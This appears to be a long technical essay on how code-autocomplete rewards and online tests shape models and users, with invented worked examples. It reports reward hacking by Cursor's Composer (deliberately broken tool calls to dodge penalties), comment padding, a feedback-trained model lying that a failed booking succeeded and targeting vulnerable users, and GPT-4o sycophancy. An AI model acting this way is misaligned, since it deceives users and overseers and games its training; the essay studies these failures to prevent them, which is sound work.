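Izzo and colleagues' PerfGD algorithm estimates the omitted term from past deployments. It assumes the team knows the general form of the data distribution but not how its summary values, such as an acceptance rate, depend on the model. The team starts with ordinary gradient steps and records these values after each one. It then divides the changes in the values by the changes in the model to get a slope, which it uses to estimate the omitted term and add it to every later step.

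Suppose the team starts at a show rate of 1 with a step size of 5. The first ordinary step lowers the rate to 0.85, and acceptance rises from 22% to 23.2%. The slope of acceptance with respect to show rate is therefore −0.012/0.15, or −0.08. The next two steps use both terms and take the rate to 0.42 and then 0.33, close to the optimum.

This calculation assumes unlimited data. With 10,000 independent displays per round, the margin of error on the slope is about 0.08, so the estimate could be zero or twice the true value. Smaller steps amplify the noise, because the same sampling error is divided by a smaller change in the model. Larger steps reduce the noise but add error if users' response is curved. Izzo and colleagues' error bound includes both effects. They tested the method only on synthetic data, where it lowered the performative loss by about 9% in a spam-filter simulation and by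 more than a factor of ten in a regression.

PerfGD also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so a filter with 12 weights needs at least 12 rounds. In the earlier illustration, users close 5% of the gap to their long-run behaviour each day, and 90% of their response appears after 45 days. If the team waits that long in each round, 12 rounds take about a year and a half. Izzo and his co-authors designed Stateful Performative Gradient Descent, described earlier, to avoid this wait.

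The requirement is impossible to meet for billions of weights, but a team could apply the method to a few settings, such as the show rate or the average suggestion length. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite a supporting argument that people react to a few summary features of a model's behaviour, not to its exact parameters.

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that is easier to run in parallel. Like Lin and Zrnic's protocol, described earlier, it fits a formula to users' responses and uses that formula to choose the best model offline. Here the formula is linear and is fitted to responses to randomly drawn models. The method also uses a model with all parameters at zero, which supplies data without any performative effect. In a credit-scoring simulation, a few thousand samples were enough for this method. A generic method, which perturbs the model in random directions and compares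 the losses, had not fully converged after a million samples.

For the show rate, the team would give each group of programmers a random rate, wait for them to adjust, and fit a line to their acceptance rates. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward during the experiment is about −0.002 per opportunity, barely worse than the stable rate's reward of zero. But programmers who see comments at every opportunity lose 0.03 each time.

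A third method, by Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) and explained in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, tries to spare users the worst models. After each deployment, the team calculates every other candidate's loss on the same data. A candidate's true loss can differ from this figure by at most Lε times the distance between the candidate and the deployed model. If even the candidate's lowest possible loss is higher than the loss of a model the team has already tried, the team discards the candidate without deploying it.

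Suppose the team shows comments at every opportunity, users accept 22% of them, and the team knows that acceptance changes by at most 0.1 per unit of show rate. At a show rate of 0.8, acceptance could be at most 24%, which is too low to earn anything, and the same is true of every rate above 0.7. If the team then tries 0.3 and earns 0.0078, it can conclude that the best rate is between about 0.26 and 0.56, leaving aside sampling error.

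The method becomes much slower with more parameters. Under the guarantee that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report, halving the average shortfall from the optimum takes about 8 times as many deployments with one parameter and, in the worst case, about 16,000 times as many with 12. The team must also be able to score every candidate on old data. For a suggestion model, that means judging suggestions that no user saw, which involves all the difficulties of correcting an acceptance log.

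Each method works only if the deployed models change users' behaviour, and some of those models will be worse than the current one. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that collecting data this way could be very expensive or even unethical. A developer who runs these experiments on programmers should at least limit how far the models can differ and how long anyone uses a bad one.

### Better service or steering

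There is a good argument for including the omitted term, since a model still influences people when the term is left out. At the stable show rate, the editor has tired users, so they accept 25% of comments, compared with 30% when it rarely shows any. A developer who accounts for this interrupts them half as often. If reading takes 3 seconds, this saves users time and also raises the developer's reward.

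The argument against is that the same term also rewards a model for making users more accepting. Suppose users accept a shown comment with probability 0.20 + 0.08s, where s is the show rate. Retraining raises the show rate only if it starts above 0.625, while gradient steps that include the omitted term raise it from anywhere above 0.3125. If the rate reaches 1, users accept 28% of comments and the reward is 0.03 per opportunity. The reward is the same whether users have learned to recognise good comments or have stopped reading them carefully.

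Results from a related setting suggest that the concern is realistic. In strategic classification, people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a model, as loan applicants might. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under standard economic assumptions about how people respond, the performatively optimal rule creates the highest social burden within a broad class of alternatives. Social burden is the effort or expense people bear to satisfy the model. In an editor, it could be the time programmers spend rewording a comment to get a better suggestion. Miller and colleagues also caution that, in social settings, the loss has to account for the side effects of changing people's data.

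How much a developer can gain by steering users, or harm them by doing so, depends on how far it can move them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner named this quantity performative power. It is defined, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out, by

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where f is an action open to the firm, such as deploying a different model, z(u) is user u's data under current conditions, and z_f(u) is the data that the user would produce if the firm took that action. The distance can measure any outcome of interest. If a company now shows comments at 62.5% of opportunities and could choose any other rate, its power over acceptance is 5 points, the rise from 25% to 30% if it almost stopped showing them.

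Performative power, P, limits how much a firm can gain from steering its users. If the firm fits its model to current data, its performative risk exceeds that of the optimal model by at most a constant times P. A firm with almost no power therefore gives up little performance by using the stable model, and can concentrate on whether its loss measures what users need. The choice between the stable and the optimal model may matter a great deal if the firm has a lot of power. P has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish changes that help users from changes that harm them.

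Any single experiment gives a lower limit on P, because P is the largest effect over all possible actions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a browser-extension experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. Combining this with assumptions about where a shopping-comparison site gets its visitors, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. The same arithmetic would work for autocomplete. If programmers start 60% of new projects with an assistant, the assistant suggests a library in half of those, and a different suggestion would change the choice 40% of the time, then the vendor can influence the library in 12% of new projects.

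This estimate would be too low if the programmers who change their choice also influence colleagues, since the method assumes that users don't affect one another. Competition should reduce performative power, and in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's simple economic model, two firms with interchangeable services have none. Assistants that learn from the same repositories may not fit that model. In the earlier example, two vendors together locked in a coding convention that neither could have locked in alone, which a measure of each firm's individual power would miss.

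## Choosing a reward that does not end in short, generic or missing suggestions

A vendor with little power over its users can still end up with a poor model. As an earlier example showed, retraining on accepted text favours whatever users accept most often, even if the users never change. The end point then depends mainly on what the developer chose to reward. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.)

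### Selection without any change in users

Suppose a model offers two kinds of completion. Short ones, such as a variable name, average 10 characters, and users accept 45% of them. Specific ones, such as a function call with all its arguments, average 60 characters, and users accept 25%. The model starts by offering both equally often, and the team fine-tunes each new model on the accepted text. Every round multiplies the odds of a short completion by 45/25, or 1.8.

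| Round | Share of short completions | Acceptance rate | Characters inserted per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 35% | 9.8 |
| 1 | 64% | 38% | 8.3 |
| 2 | 76% | 40% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 85% | 42% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 91% | 43% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 95% | 44% | 5.0 |

A team that watched only the acceptance rate would see it improve five times in a row, while the text users get from each suggestion falls by almost half. The loop also looks healthy by the earlier test of comparing successive changes, because each change in the share is smaller than the last, and the ratio of each change to the one before it approaches 0.56.

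The multiplication happens separately in each context, so a flexible enough model keeps specific completions wherever users accept them more often than short ones. There may be few such contexts, because a short completion is often the beginning of a longer one and is then right at least as often. If each word has a 90% chance of being what the user wanted, a one-word completion is right 90% of the time and a six-word completion 53%.

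Reward-weighted regression refits a model to its own outputs, weighting each output by its reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2021) proves that repeating this leads to the policy with the highest reward if the model can set the probability of every action in every state separately. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies refitting only to successful outputs, as in fine-tuning on accepted text, and notes that the two updates are equivalent if all rewards are positive and the first model gives every action some probability. The loop in the example is therefore working correctly, and it produces short completions because they are the best policy for acceptance.

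The same process makes suggestions generic. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that retraining a model only on the outputs people picked raises its average reward, shrinks the variance of that reward to zero, and makes the model converge to the outputs with the highest reward. In an editor, wording that only a minority of users prefer would disappear unless the model could recognise those users. The caption experiment described earlier suggests that people's own writing would also become more predictable, which could make suggestions generic faster.

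*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that users' average reward rises if the selection signal is positively correlated with what they value, and warns that a negative correlation leaves the model vulnerable. The paper is about malicious selection, but a badly chosen metric can do the same damage. In the example, users accept short completions more often but get an average of only 4.5 characters from each one shown, compared with 15 from each specific completion.

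Mixing in data that the model didn't influence limits the drift toward short completions. If 30% of each training set is a fixed collection of human edits, half of them short, the share of short completions settles at 73% instead of approaching 100%. If the fixed edits make up half of each training set, it settles at 62.5%.

### GitHub's change of metric

In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour a high volume of simple, short suggestions. It then began to optimise for accepted and retained characters and other measures as well. The account gives no figures on whether suggestions had become shorter.

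The change was probably one of emphasis, because GitHub was already measuring retention two years before it described the change. In *How GitHub Copilot is getting better at understanding your code*, GitHub (2023) reported the benefit of showing the model the code after the cursor as a 10% relative rise in accepted completions. Two months later, in an interview that GitHub (2023) published, one of its engineers said another improvement had raised both the acceptance rate and the characters retained.

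The 2025 model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. In an early version, though, reinforcement learning over-optimised for longer completions, and the model added too many comments. Comments are an easy way to lengthen a completion because they can't stop the code from compiling. GitHub added guardrails that penalise unnecessary comments.

In the worked example, weighting each accepted completion by its length reverses the direction of the failure. A specific completion then earns 15 points per display and a short one 4.5, so the odds of a specific completion rise by a factor of 3.3 per round. After five rounds, specific completions make up 99.8% of the suggestions. If the model can also produce a 100-character completion that users accept almost as often, that one comes to dominate instead.

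### Whether fewer suggestions means a drift towards silence

An acceptance rate can also rise because the model shows fewer suggestions. Suppose that out of 100 opportunities, 20 have an 80% chance of acceptance, 30 have a 40% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. A model that shows a suggestion every time gets 33 acceptances, a rate of 33%. If it shows only the best 20, the rate rises to 80%, but users accept only 16 suggestions. Rewarding the rate therefore pushes the model towards showing few or no suggestions.

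Cursor's illustrative reward is highest when the model shows fewer suggestions, only the 50 with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Users accept 28 of these, which gives a reward of 15.5 points. Showing every suggestion gives 8 points, and showing only the best 20 gives 11.

Published figures allow a rough check of real products. The change in suggestions shown, multiplied by the change in acceptance rate, gives the change in accepted suggestions. Jackson and Jain report both changes for Cursor Tab, and GitHub reports them for its three 2025 releases of next edit suggestions, the Copilot feature that proposes changes near the cursor.

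| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions | Hide rate | Hidden suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% | not reported | unknown |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% | −17.5% | −3% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% | −20.0% | −35% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% | −25.6% | −44% |

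The products are calculations, not published results. They assume that the figures for each release come from a single comparison, that the changes are relative, that GitHub measures acceptance and hiding per suggestion shown, and that both groups had equally many opportunities. GitHub publishes no margins of error for these tests. Copilot's main 2026 experiments had margins of 7 to 10 points on accepted suggestions, and if the 2025 margins were similar, the +1% and −4% could both be due to chance.

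Judging by these figures, neither product was cutting suggestions in a way that hurt users. The May release followed complaints that the model suggested too much, and it seems to have removed nearly a fifth of the suggestions without reducing acceptances. If the November release changed only which suggestions appeared, users had accepted the withdrawn ones less than a fifth as often as the average suggestion. But if the remaining suggestions also improved, their additional acceptances could hide a larger loss from the withdrawn ones.

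Together, the May and November releases would have cut suggestions by 39% and acceptances by about 4%. If GitHub made several more cuts of that size, acceptances would probably begin to fall faster, because the suggestions users were most likely to reject would already be gone. The figures also leave out the length of suggestions, so users could accept as many as before and get less code.

A model can also make too many suggestions. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, describe a Copilot model that predicts where in a file the user will edit next. Early versions jumped too often because the training data had far fewer examples of staying in place than of jumping. Fine-tuning on accepted text also lacks examples of when to suggest nothing, because users can't accept a suggestion that the model didn't make.

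### How Composer avoided penalties

Cursor's Composer exploited the way its engineers turned outcomes into rewards. It acts through tool calls, which are formatted instructions to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues report that their training system at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those examples were discarded.

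Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard task succeeds 10% of the time. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, its average reward is −0.15, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Broken calls produce no training examples, so they are never penalized. Because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely even though no example rewarded them. The engineers fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

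The clarifying questions mentioned earlier worked in a similar way. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. In Tab's illustrative reward, the incentive to hold back reverses once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. The engineers noticed Composer's problem by monitoring the share of edits. They have not published what the quirk was or how they corrected it.

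Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than a simulated benchmark does, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That holds only if the users' dissatisfaction is measured. With the broken calls, the training system threw away the records that showed the problem.

Cursor also tests Composer with measures that are harder to improve by avoiding work. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But if the first measure is a share of the edits made, a model could still raise it by making only safe edits.

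### The same suggestions under different rewards

Suppose that at one kind of opportunity a model can show nothing, a short completion, a specific one, or the specific one with a needless 40-character comment. Users accept the commented version 24% of the time, and half of those who accept it delete the comment within five minutes.

| Option | Chance of acceptance | Threshold reward | Accepted characters | Retained characters | Seconds saved |
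|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, 10 characters | 45% | 0.20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| Specific, 60 characters | 25% | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Specific with comment, 100 characters | 24% | −0.01 | 24 | 19.2 | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that a short completion takes 1 second to read and saves 3 seconds of typing, and that a specific one takes 3 seconds to read, 2 to edit and 20 to write unaided. It also assumes that the comment adds 1 second to reading and 1 second to editing.

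Rewarding acceptance favours the short completion. The threshold reward does too, and it scores the specific completion no higher than showing no suggestion. Both character-count rewards favour the completion with the needless comment. Counting only retained characters would favour the version without the comment if at least 94% of the users who accepted the comment deleted it before retention was measured, but people often leave harmless text in place.

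A single threshold fails here because the break-even chance of acceptance depends on length. It is 33% for the short completion and 17% for the specific one, by the earlier formula for time saved. A 25% threshold is therefore too lenient for short suggestions and too strict for specific ones. Cursor's production reward, which accounts for length, may correct this.

Rewards based on acceptance also depend on who sees the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted more in the past. The most important predictors in the paper's model were the developer's own acceptance ratio and the version of the editor. An autocomplete model that learns this pattern can raise its reward by showing suggestions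 mainly to developers who are likely to accept them.

In the earlier example with frequent accepters, a fifth of users accept 60% of suggestions and the rest accept 15%. If the model can tell the two groups apart, a 25% threshold would leave four fifths of users with no suggestions. That might suit some of them, but others may accept rarely because they only want long, specific help, which is worth showing even at a lower chance of acceptance.

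Duvvur and colleagues score a predicted jump by how closely it matches where the user's cursor went next, and penalise unnecessary jumps, so the reward doesn't depend on acceptance. In the first A/B test, before this training, long-distance suggestions had increased the code written through next edit suggestions by 23%, but users rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Training with this reward increased the code written this way and reduced rejections. The reward could still favour obvious moves over useful ones. It would also credit the model for its own influence if the recorded users had been following its suggestions.

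### Copilot's 2026 results

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports the clearest published case of acceptances and retained characters diverging. Microsoft's teams replaced two models, one for continuing code at the cursor and one for edits elsewhere, with a single model. They tested the new model alone and then together with four changes to the editor. Each figure below is the change per user, with its 95% margin of error.

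| Measure | New model alone | New model with editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +7.7% ± 6.9 | +4.8% ± 6.2 |
| Accepted | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Retained characters, 30 seconds | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |
| Retained characters, 5 minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |

With the new model alone, users accepted slightly more suggestions, though not significantly so, but retained characters fell by 13%, which works out to about 16% fewer per accepted suggestion. A team that tracked only the number of acceptances would have missed this decline.

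The teams had seen retained characters fall in an earlier experiment and suspected that users were accepting suggestions that started well but were too short or incomplete, then rewriting them. They added 908 rewritten, longer completions to the training data and gave each ten times the usual weight. They also added a second grader that rejects, for example, a test without an assertion when the reference answer has one.

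The average insertion then grew from 38 to 59 characters in an offline test, but five later candidates still had significant losses in retained characters. The final model, trained the same way, still lost 13% on its own, so longer suggestions were not enough.

It is less clear why the loss shrank after the editor changes. The two experiments differ by 10 points, only slightly more than the combined margin of about 9. When the teams tested the four editor changes one at a time, none had a significant effect on retained characters. Some of the recovery may therefore be due to chance.

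Counting retained characters has other limitations. The teams cap each user's total at 35,000 characters to keep a few heavy users from dominating the average, so a drop from 60,000 to 40,000 doesn't change the measure. It also counts text as retained even if the user deletes it after six minutes, and it doesn't measure whether the code is correct.

### Graders and scorecards

A language model that grades suggestions can judge things that a character count misses, but adding simple rules to its score can bring back the old problems. The Microsoft teams wanted the model to propose several linked edits at once, so they tried adding 0.1 to the reward for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, and subtracting 0.1 for a single edit. The bonus applied only if the grader scored the response at least 0.7 for quality.

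Even with that condition, the models learned to add meaningless edits such as trivial comments. Nine candidates trained with the bonus proposed a median of 1.41 edits per response, and the offline judge accepted 30.7% of their suggestions. For nine trained without it, the figures were 1.33 and 34.4%. The groups differed in other ways, so the teams make no statistical claim, but they dropped the bonus and left such trade-offs to the grader.

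Graders also miss errors. The main grader had 14 quality criteria but did not reliably flag edits that the model inserted in the wrong place, so the teams wrote a separate grader for that error. The final reward is zero if a response fails the separate grader. In an editor, gaps in a grader are hard to find in advance because nobody knows which errors training will increase.

A grader can also encourage a model to make no suggestion. Copilot's grader passes a decision to make no edit at a score of 0.5, while an edit needs 0.8. The scores come from different instructions and aren't directly comparable, and the teams found that leniency towards making no edit in ambiguous cases gave better results with users. Still, a team that uses such a rule should track how often the model abstains on a fixed set of contexts. Copilot's first unified model abstained in 55% of them and the final one in 47%,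 so training did not make it abstain more often.

A scorecard with guardrail measures, like the one the teams use to approve candidates, is harder to game than a single reward because gains on one measure don't cancel losses on another. But a guardrail with a wide margin lets real losses through. In the first phase of Copilot's project, dismissals rose by 16% with a margin of 19 points, so the rise counted as no significant change. Two earlier candidates met all the quantitative criteria, but testers then found that they made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated code.

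Testing many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. The teams reported 12 measures for each of their 24 candidates without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The 10% drop in dismissals in the second phase is not statistically significant after correcting for the 12 measures alone.

### Warning signs

The most useful warning signs are measures of what users get per opportunity, because these fall when the model suggests nothing. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) measures characters per opportunity, the amount of text the model contributes after each user input. In its A/B test, a faster model kept this figure and the acceptance rate about the same, while accepted lines per user rose by 9.6%, so a team needs to track both totals per user and rates per opportunity.

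What people do with a suggestion after accepting it also matters. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) records how often people accept a suggestion and then modify or delete it, and includes deliberately wrong suggestions as attention checks.

| Reward | Possible end point | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Short completions, or only the safest ones | The rate rises while characters per opportunity fall |
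| Threshold reward | No suggestions for some users or contexts | Accepted suggestions per opportunity fall, or more users see none |
| Accepted characters | Long completions padded with comments | Users delete more of what they accept, and comments take up a larger share |
| Retained characters | Padding that nobody bothers to delete | Less text survives to the next day or to code review than to five minutes |
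| Match with the user's next action | Only obvious edits | Predictions improve but suggestions save no time |
| Grader | Text that suits the grader's instructions | Grader scores rise while users' dismissals don't fall |
| Scorecard | Many small losses, each too small to detect | A long-run holdout group does better than everyone else |

None of these signs proves that the reward is at fault. Characters per opportunity may fall because programmers have started using an agent for large changes and autocomplete for small ones. Comparing the results with those of a group on a frozen model would help separate the two causes.

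Recovery is much easier if the team acts on a warning sign early. In the example with short and specific completions, suppose the team switches to weighting by accepted characters after five rounds, when short completions make up 95% of suggestions. Specific completions regain the majority after three more rounds. If the team waits twenty rounds, the model offers about one specific completion for every 127,000 short ones, and recovery takes ten rounds even with unlimited data. A log of 100,000 suggestions would probably contain no accepted specific completion, so retraining could not increase their share, and the team would have to add specific completions to the training data by hand.

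## Removing the incentive to make users more accepting

Any reward based on acceptance rises when users become more willing to accept the same suggestions. Ordinary retraining omits the gradient term that would reward a model for changing users in this way, but the team's choice of which models to release can still favour models that do so.

### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning algorithms that change their own input data. An incentive exists when some behaviour would raise the score, and it is hidden when the algorithm wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring rule stays the same.

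One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The agent's reward at each step is as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers want an agent that maximises only its current reward, so the correct behaviour here is to defect. In an editor, cooperation would correspond to giving up some acceptances now to make users more accepting later.

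Step-by-step training hides this incentive. By the time the agent moves, its previous move is fixed, and defecting earns 0.5 more whatever that move was. The benefit of cooperating comes one step later, and training credits it to the later move. Agents trained this way almost never learned to cooperate.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. An agent that happens to cooperate gets the delayed benefit and scores well, so the outer loop copies it. Agents in large populations with frequent selection often learned to cooperate, although the reward and the step-by-step training were unchanged.

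Some populations cooperated even when selection took place after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its score already includes the benefit when the outer loop compares agents. Krueger and colleagues also found this kind of failure without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Most of its records of cooperation followed earlier cooperation, which made cooperation look better than it was. A team could make the same mistake by pooling logs from several model versions that have each had their own users for months. The version that made its users most accepting will have the best acceptance figures.

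The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so an agent that cooperates passes the benefit to whichever agent arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. By design, users became more interested in the topics they were shown, and those who liked their recommendations visited more often. The outer loop made recommendations accurate sooner and changed users' interests more. Above 60% accuracy, systems selected by the outer loop also changed users more than other systems with the same accuracy. Swapping made no significant difference to this drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this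 simulation, because the users in each copy change differently and so need different recommendations.

### Online tests as an outer loop

A company that chooses releases by online test runs an outer loop of this kind. Cursor's training step responds to rewards that arrive soon after each suggestion. Suppose a candidate model is no better than the current one on its first day, but raises users' acceptance rate by another 0.1 percentage points each day after that. (The numbers in this section's autocomplete examples are invented.) Between two checkpoints two hours apart, acceptance changes by less than 0.01 points, which is too little for any training step to detect. In a 14-day test, the candidate's advantage grows from 0 on day one to 1.3 points on day 14, an average of 0.65. If the current model has a 30% acceptance rate, the candidate appears to have a rate of 30.65%, and the company may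 ship it for that reason.

Reliably detecting a gain of 0.65 points takes about 78,000 displays per group, before any correction for clustering. But a company that releases whichever candidate scores highest will act on differences of this size whether or not they are significant.

Longer tests better show how users eventually respond, but they also select more strongly for models that make users more accepting. Suppose the candidates' day-one effects on acceptance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Suppose also that each candidate changes users in a way that shifts acceptance by a further amount each day, and that these daily shifts are independent of the day-one effects and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, so that some candidates tire users and others make them more accepting. On average, changes in users then account for about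 10% of the winner's gain in a 5-day test, 54% in a 14-day test and 84% in a 28-day test.

The next test won't detect the problem, because by then the company has shipped the candidate to everyone, so both groups contain users who have become more accepting. As with other slow changes, measuring the total effect requires a long-run holdout group.

The people who run the tests can also bias the results. Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026), in *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*, point out that the employees who build features usually also choose what to test, and that companies reward them for measured effects, which tend to be too high. They propose sample splitting, which generally means choosing a winner on one set of users and measuring its effect on another, and shrinkage, which reduces measured effects towards zero. Both help when a candidate wins by luck. Sample splitting wouldn't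 catch the candidate in the example, because the second set of users would become more accepting too.

Offline tests can't reward a model for changing users, because no user takes part. Jackson and colleagues run each new Composer checkpoint through a set of offline tests before deploying it, which can happen every five hours. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes replaying recorded editing sessions and scoring a candidate model's suggestions against human-labelled reference answers. A candidate that improves online but not on such a test is worth investigating, but the gap isn't proof that the model changed its users, because Copilot's other offline scores predicted online results poorly.

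### Language models trained on user feedback

The best experimental evidence that models learn to exploit users comes from chat assistants. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each round, the researchers collected conversations with the newest model and trained on those, much as an autocomplete developer would.

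The model behaved acceptably almost all the time at first, but developed harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one task, it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful gave better ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

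When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with people) and toxicity were the same as before training. An average over all users would not reveal this problem.

Mixing in safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the total. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lying, but the model then tried to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

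These results show models exploiting weaknesses users already had, not changing users over weeks. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm. The closest case to changing users is a task in which people were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to react that way, which they admit is unrealistic.

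A commercial product has since shown a similar failure with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. The small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. The new model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI started to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

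Both the reward and the online test favoured a model that pleased people, but neither measured whether this was good for them. User feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in models before any feedback training, although that finding did not hold for OpenAI's base models.

Inline suggestions give a model much less room to make users more accepting. It can't argue with or flatter a programmer in a few lines of grey text, and the code has to run. But as in the booking task, a user who presses Tab after a second's glance can't see every error. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and co-authors in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters on coding questions. The likeliest equivalent in autocomplete is code that looks right at a glance, which would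 get the most reward from users who check least. A suggestion model might be able to identify these users from their recent edits, which it receives as input. Prose autocomplete has more scope for persuasion, as the experiments with opinionated writing assistants showed.

### Taking users' readiness out of the score

The simplest remedy is to shorten the reward horizon. Cursor's training step already uses a short horizon, and a team could do the same in its online tests by judging candidates on their first day. The candidate in the example would then score zero. But first-day results include any novelty effect and penalise a good model that people need time to learn.

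A team could instead estimate the first-day effect and the daily trend separately. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) attributes trends like this to user learning and estimates them to predict a feature's long-term effect. Ranking candidates by that prediction would make the problem worse, because the candidate in the example would get credit for all its future gains in acceptance. Estimating the trend separately helps only if someone then decides whether it should count.

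The editor could also use an equivalent of context swapping, assigning each user at random to the candidate or the current model every day. Any extra readiness to accept would then benefit both models equally, and the measured advantage would fall from 0.65 points to zero. But users might find the daily changes irritating, and the test would also fail to detect a model that slowly tires people.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be and a system that tries to influence it could do harm. People's preferences are an example, and so, arguably, is a programmer's readiness to accept code. Their method rewards the system only for effects on the outcome that don't pass through the delicate state. To calculate the reward, the designers replace the delicate state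 with an estimate of what it would have been under some default action.

In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent trained with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

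For an autocomplete release, let A(m, u) be the acceptance rate when model m makes suggestions to users whose habits formed under model u. The total difference between a new model and an old one then splits into two parts:

A(new, new) − A(old, old) = [A(new, old) − A(old, old)] + [A(new, new) − A(new, old)].

The first bracket is the effect of better suggestions on unchanged users, and the second is the effect of the change in users. A team can estimate both by switching half of each group to the other model at the end of the test. In the example, the results on day 15 would be as follows.

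| Users' habits formed with | Shown the current model | Shown the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Candidate | 31.4% | 31.4% |

The candidate's suggestions make no difference in either row, so the whole gain comes from users. A novelty reaction to the switch could distort these figures. The calculation also doesn't credit the candidate for improving users' code, because users bring their files with them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments generally can't identify such effects over many steps without further assumptions.

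In a rerun of the news simulation with 100 random seeds, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but later increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

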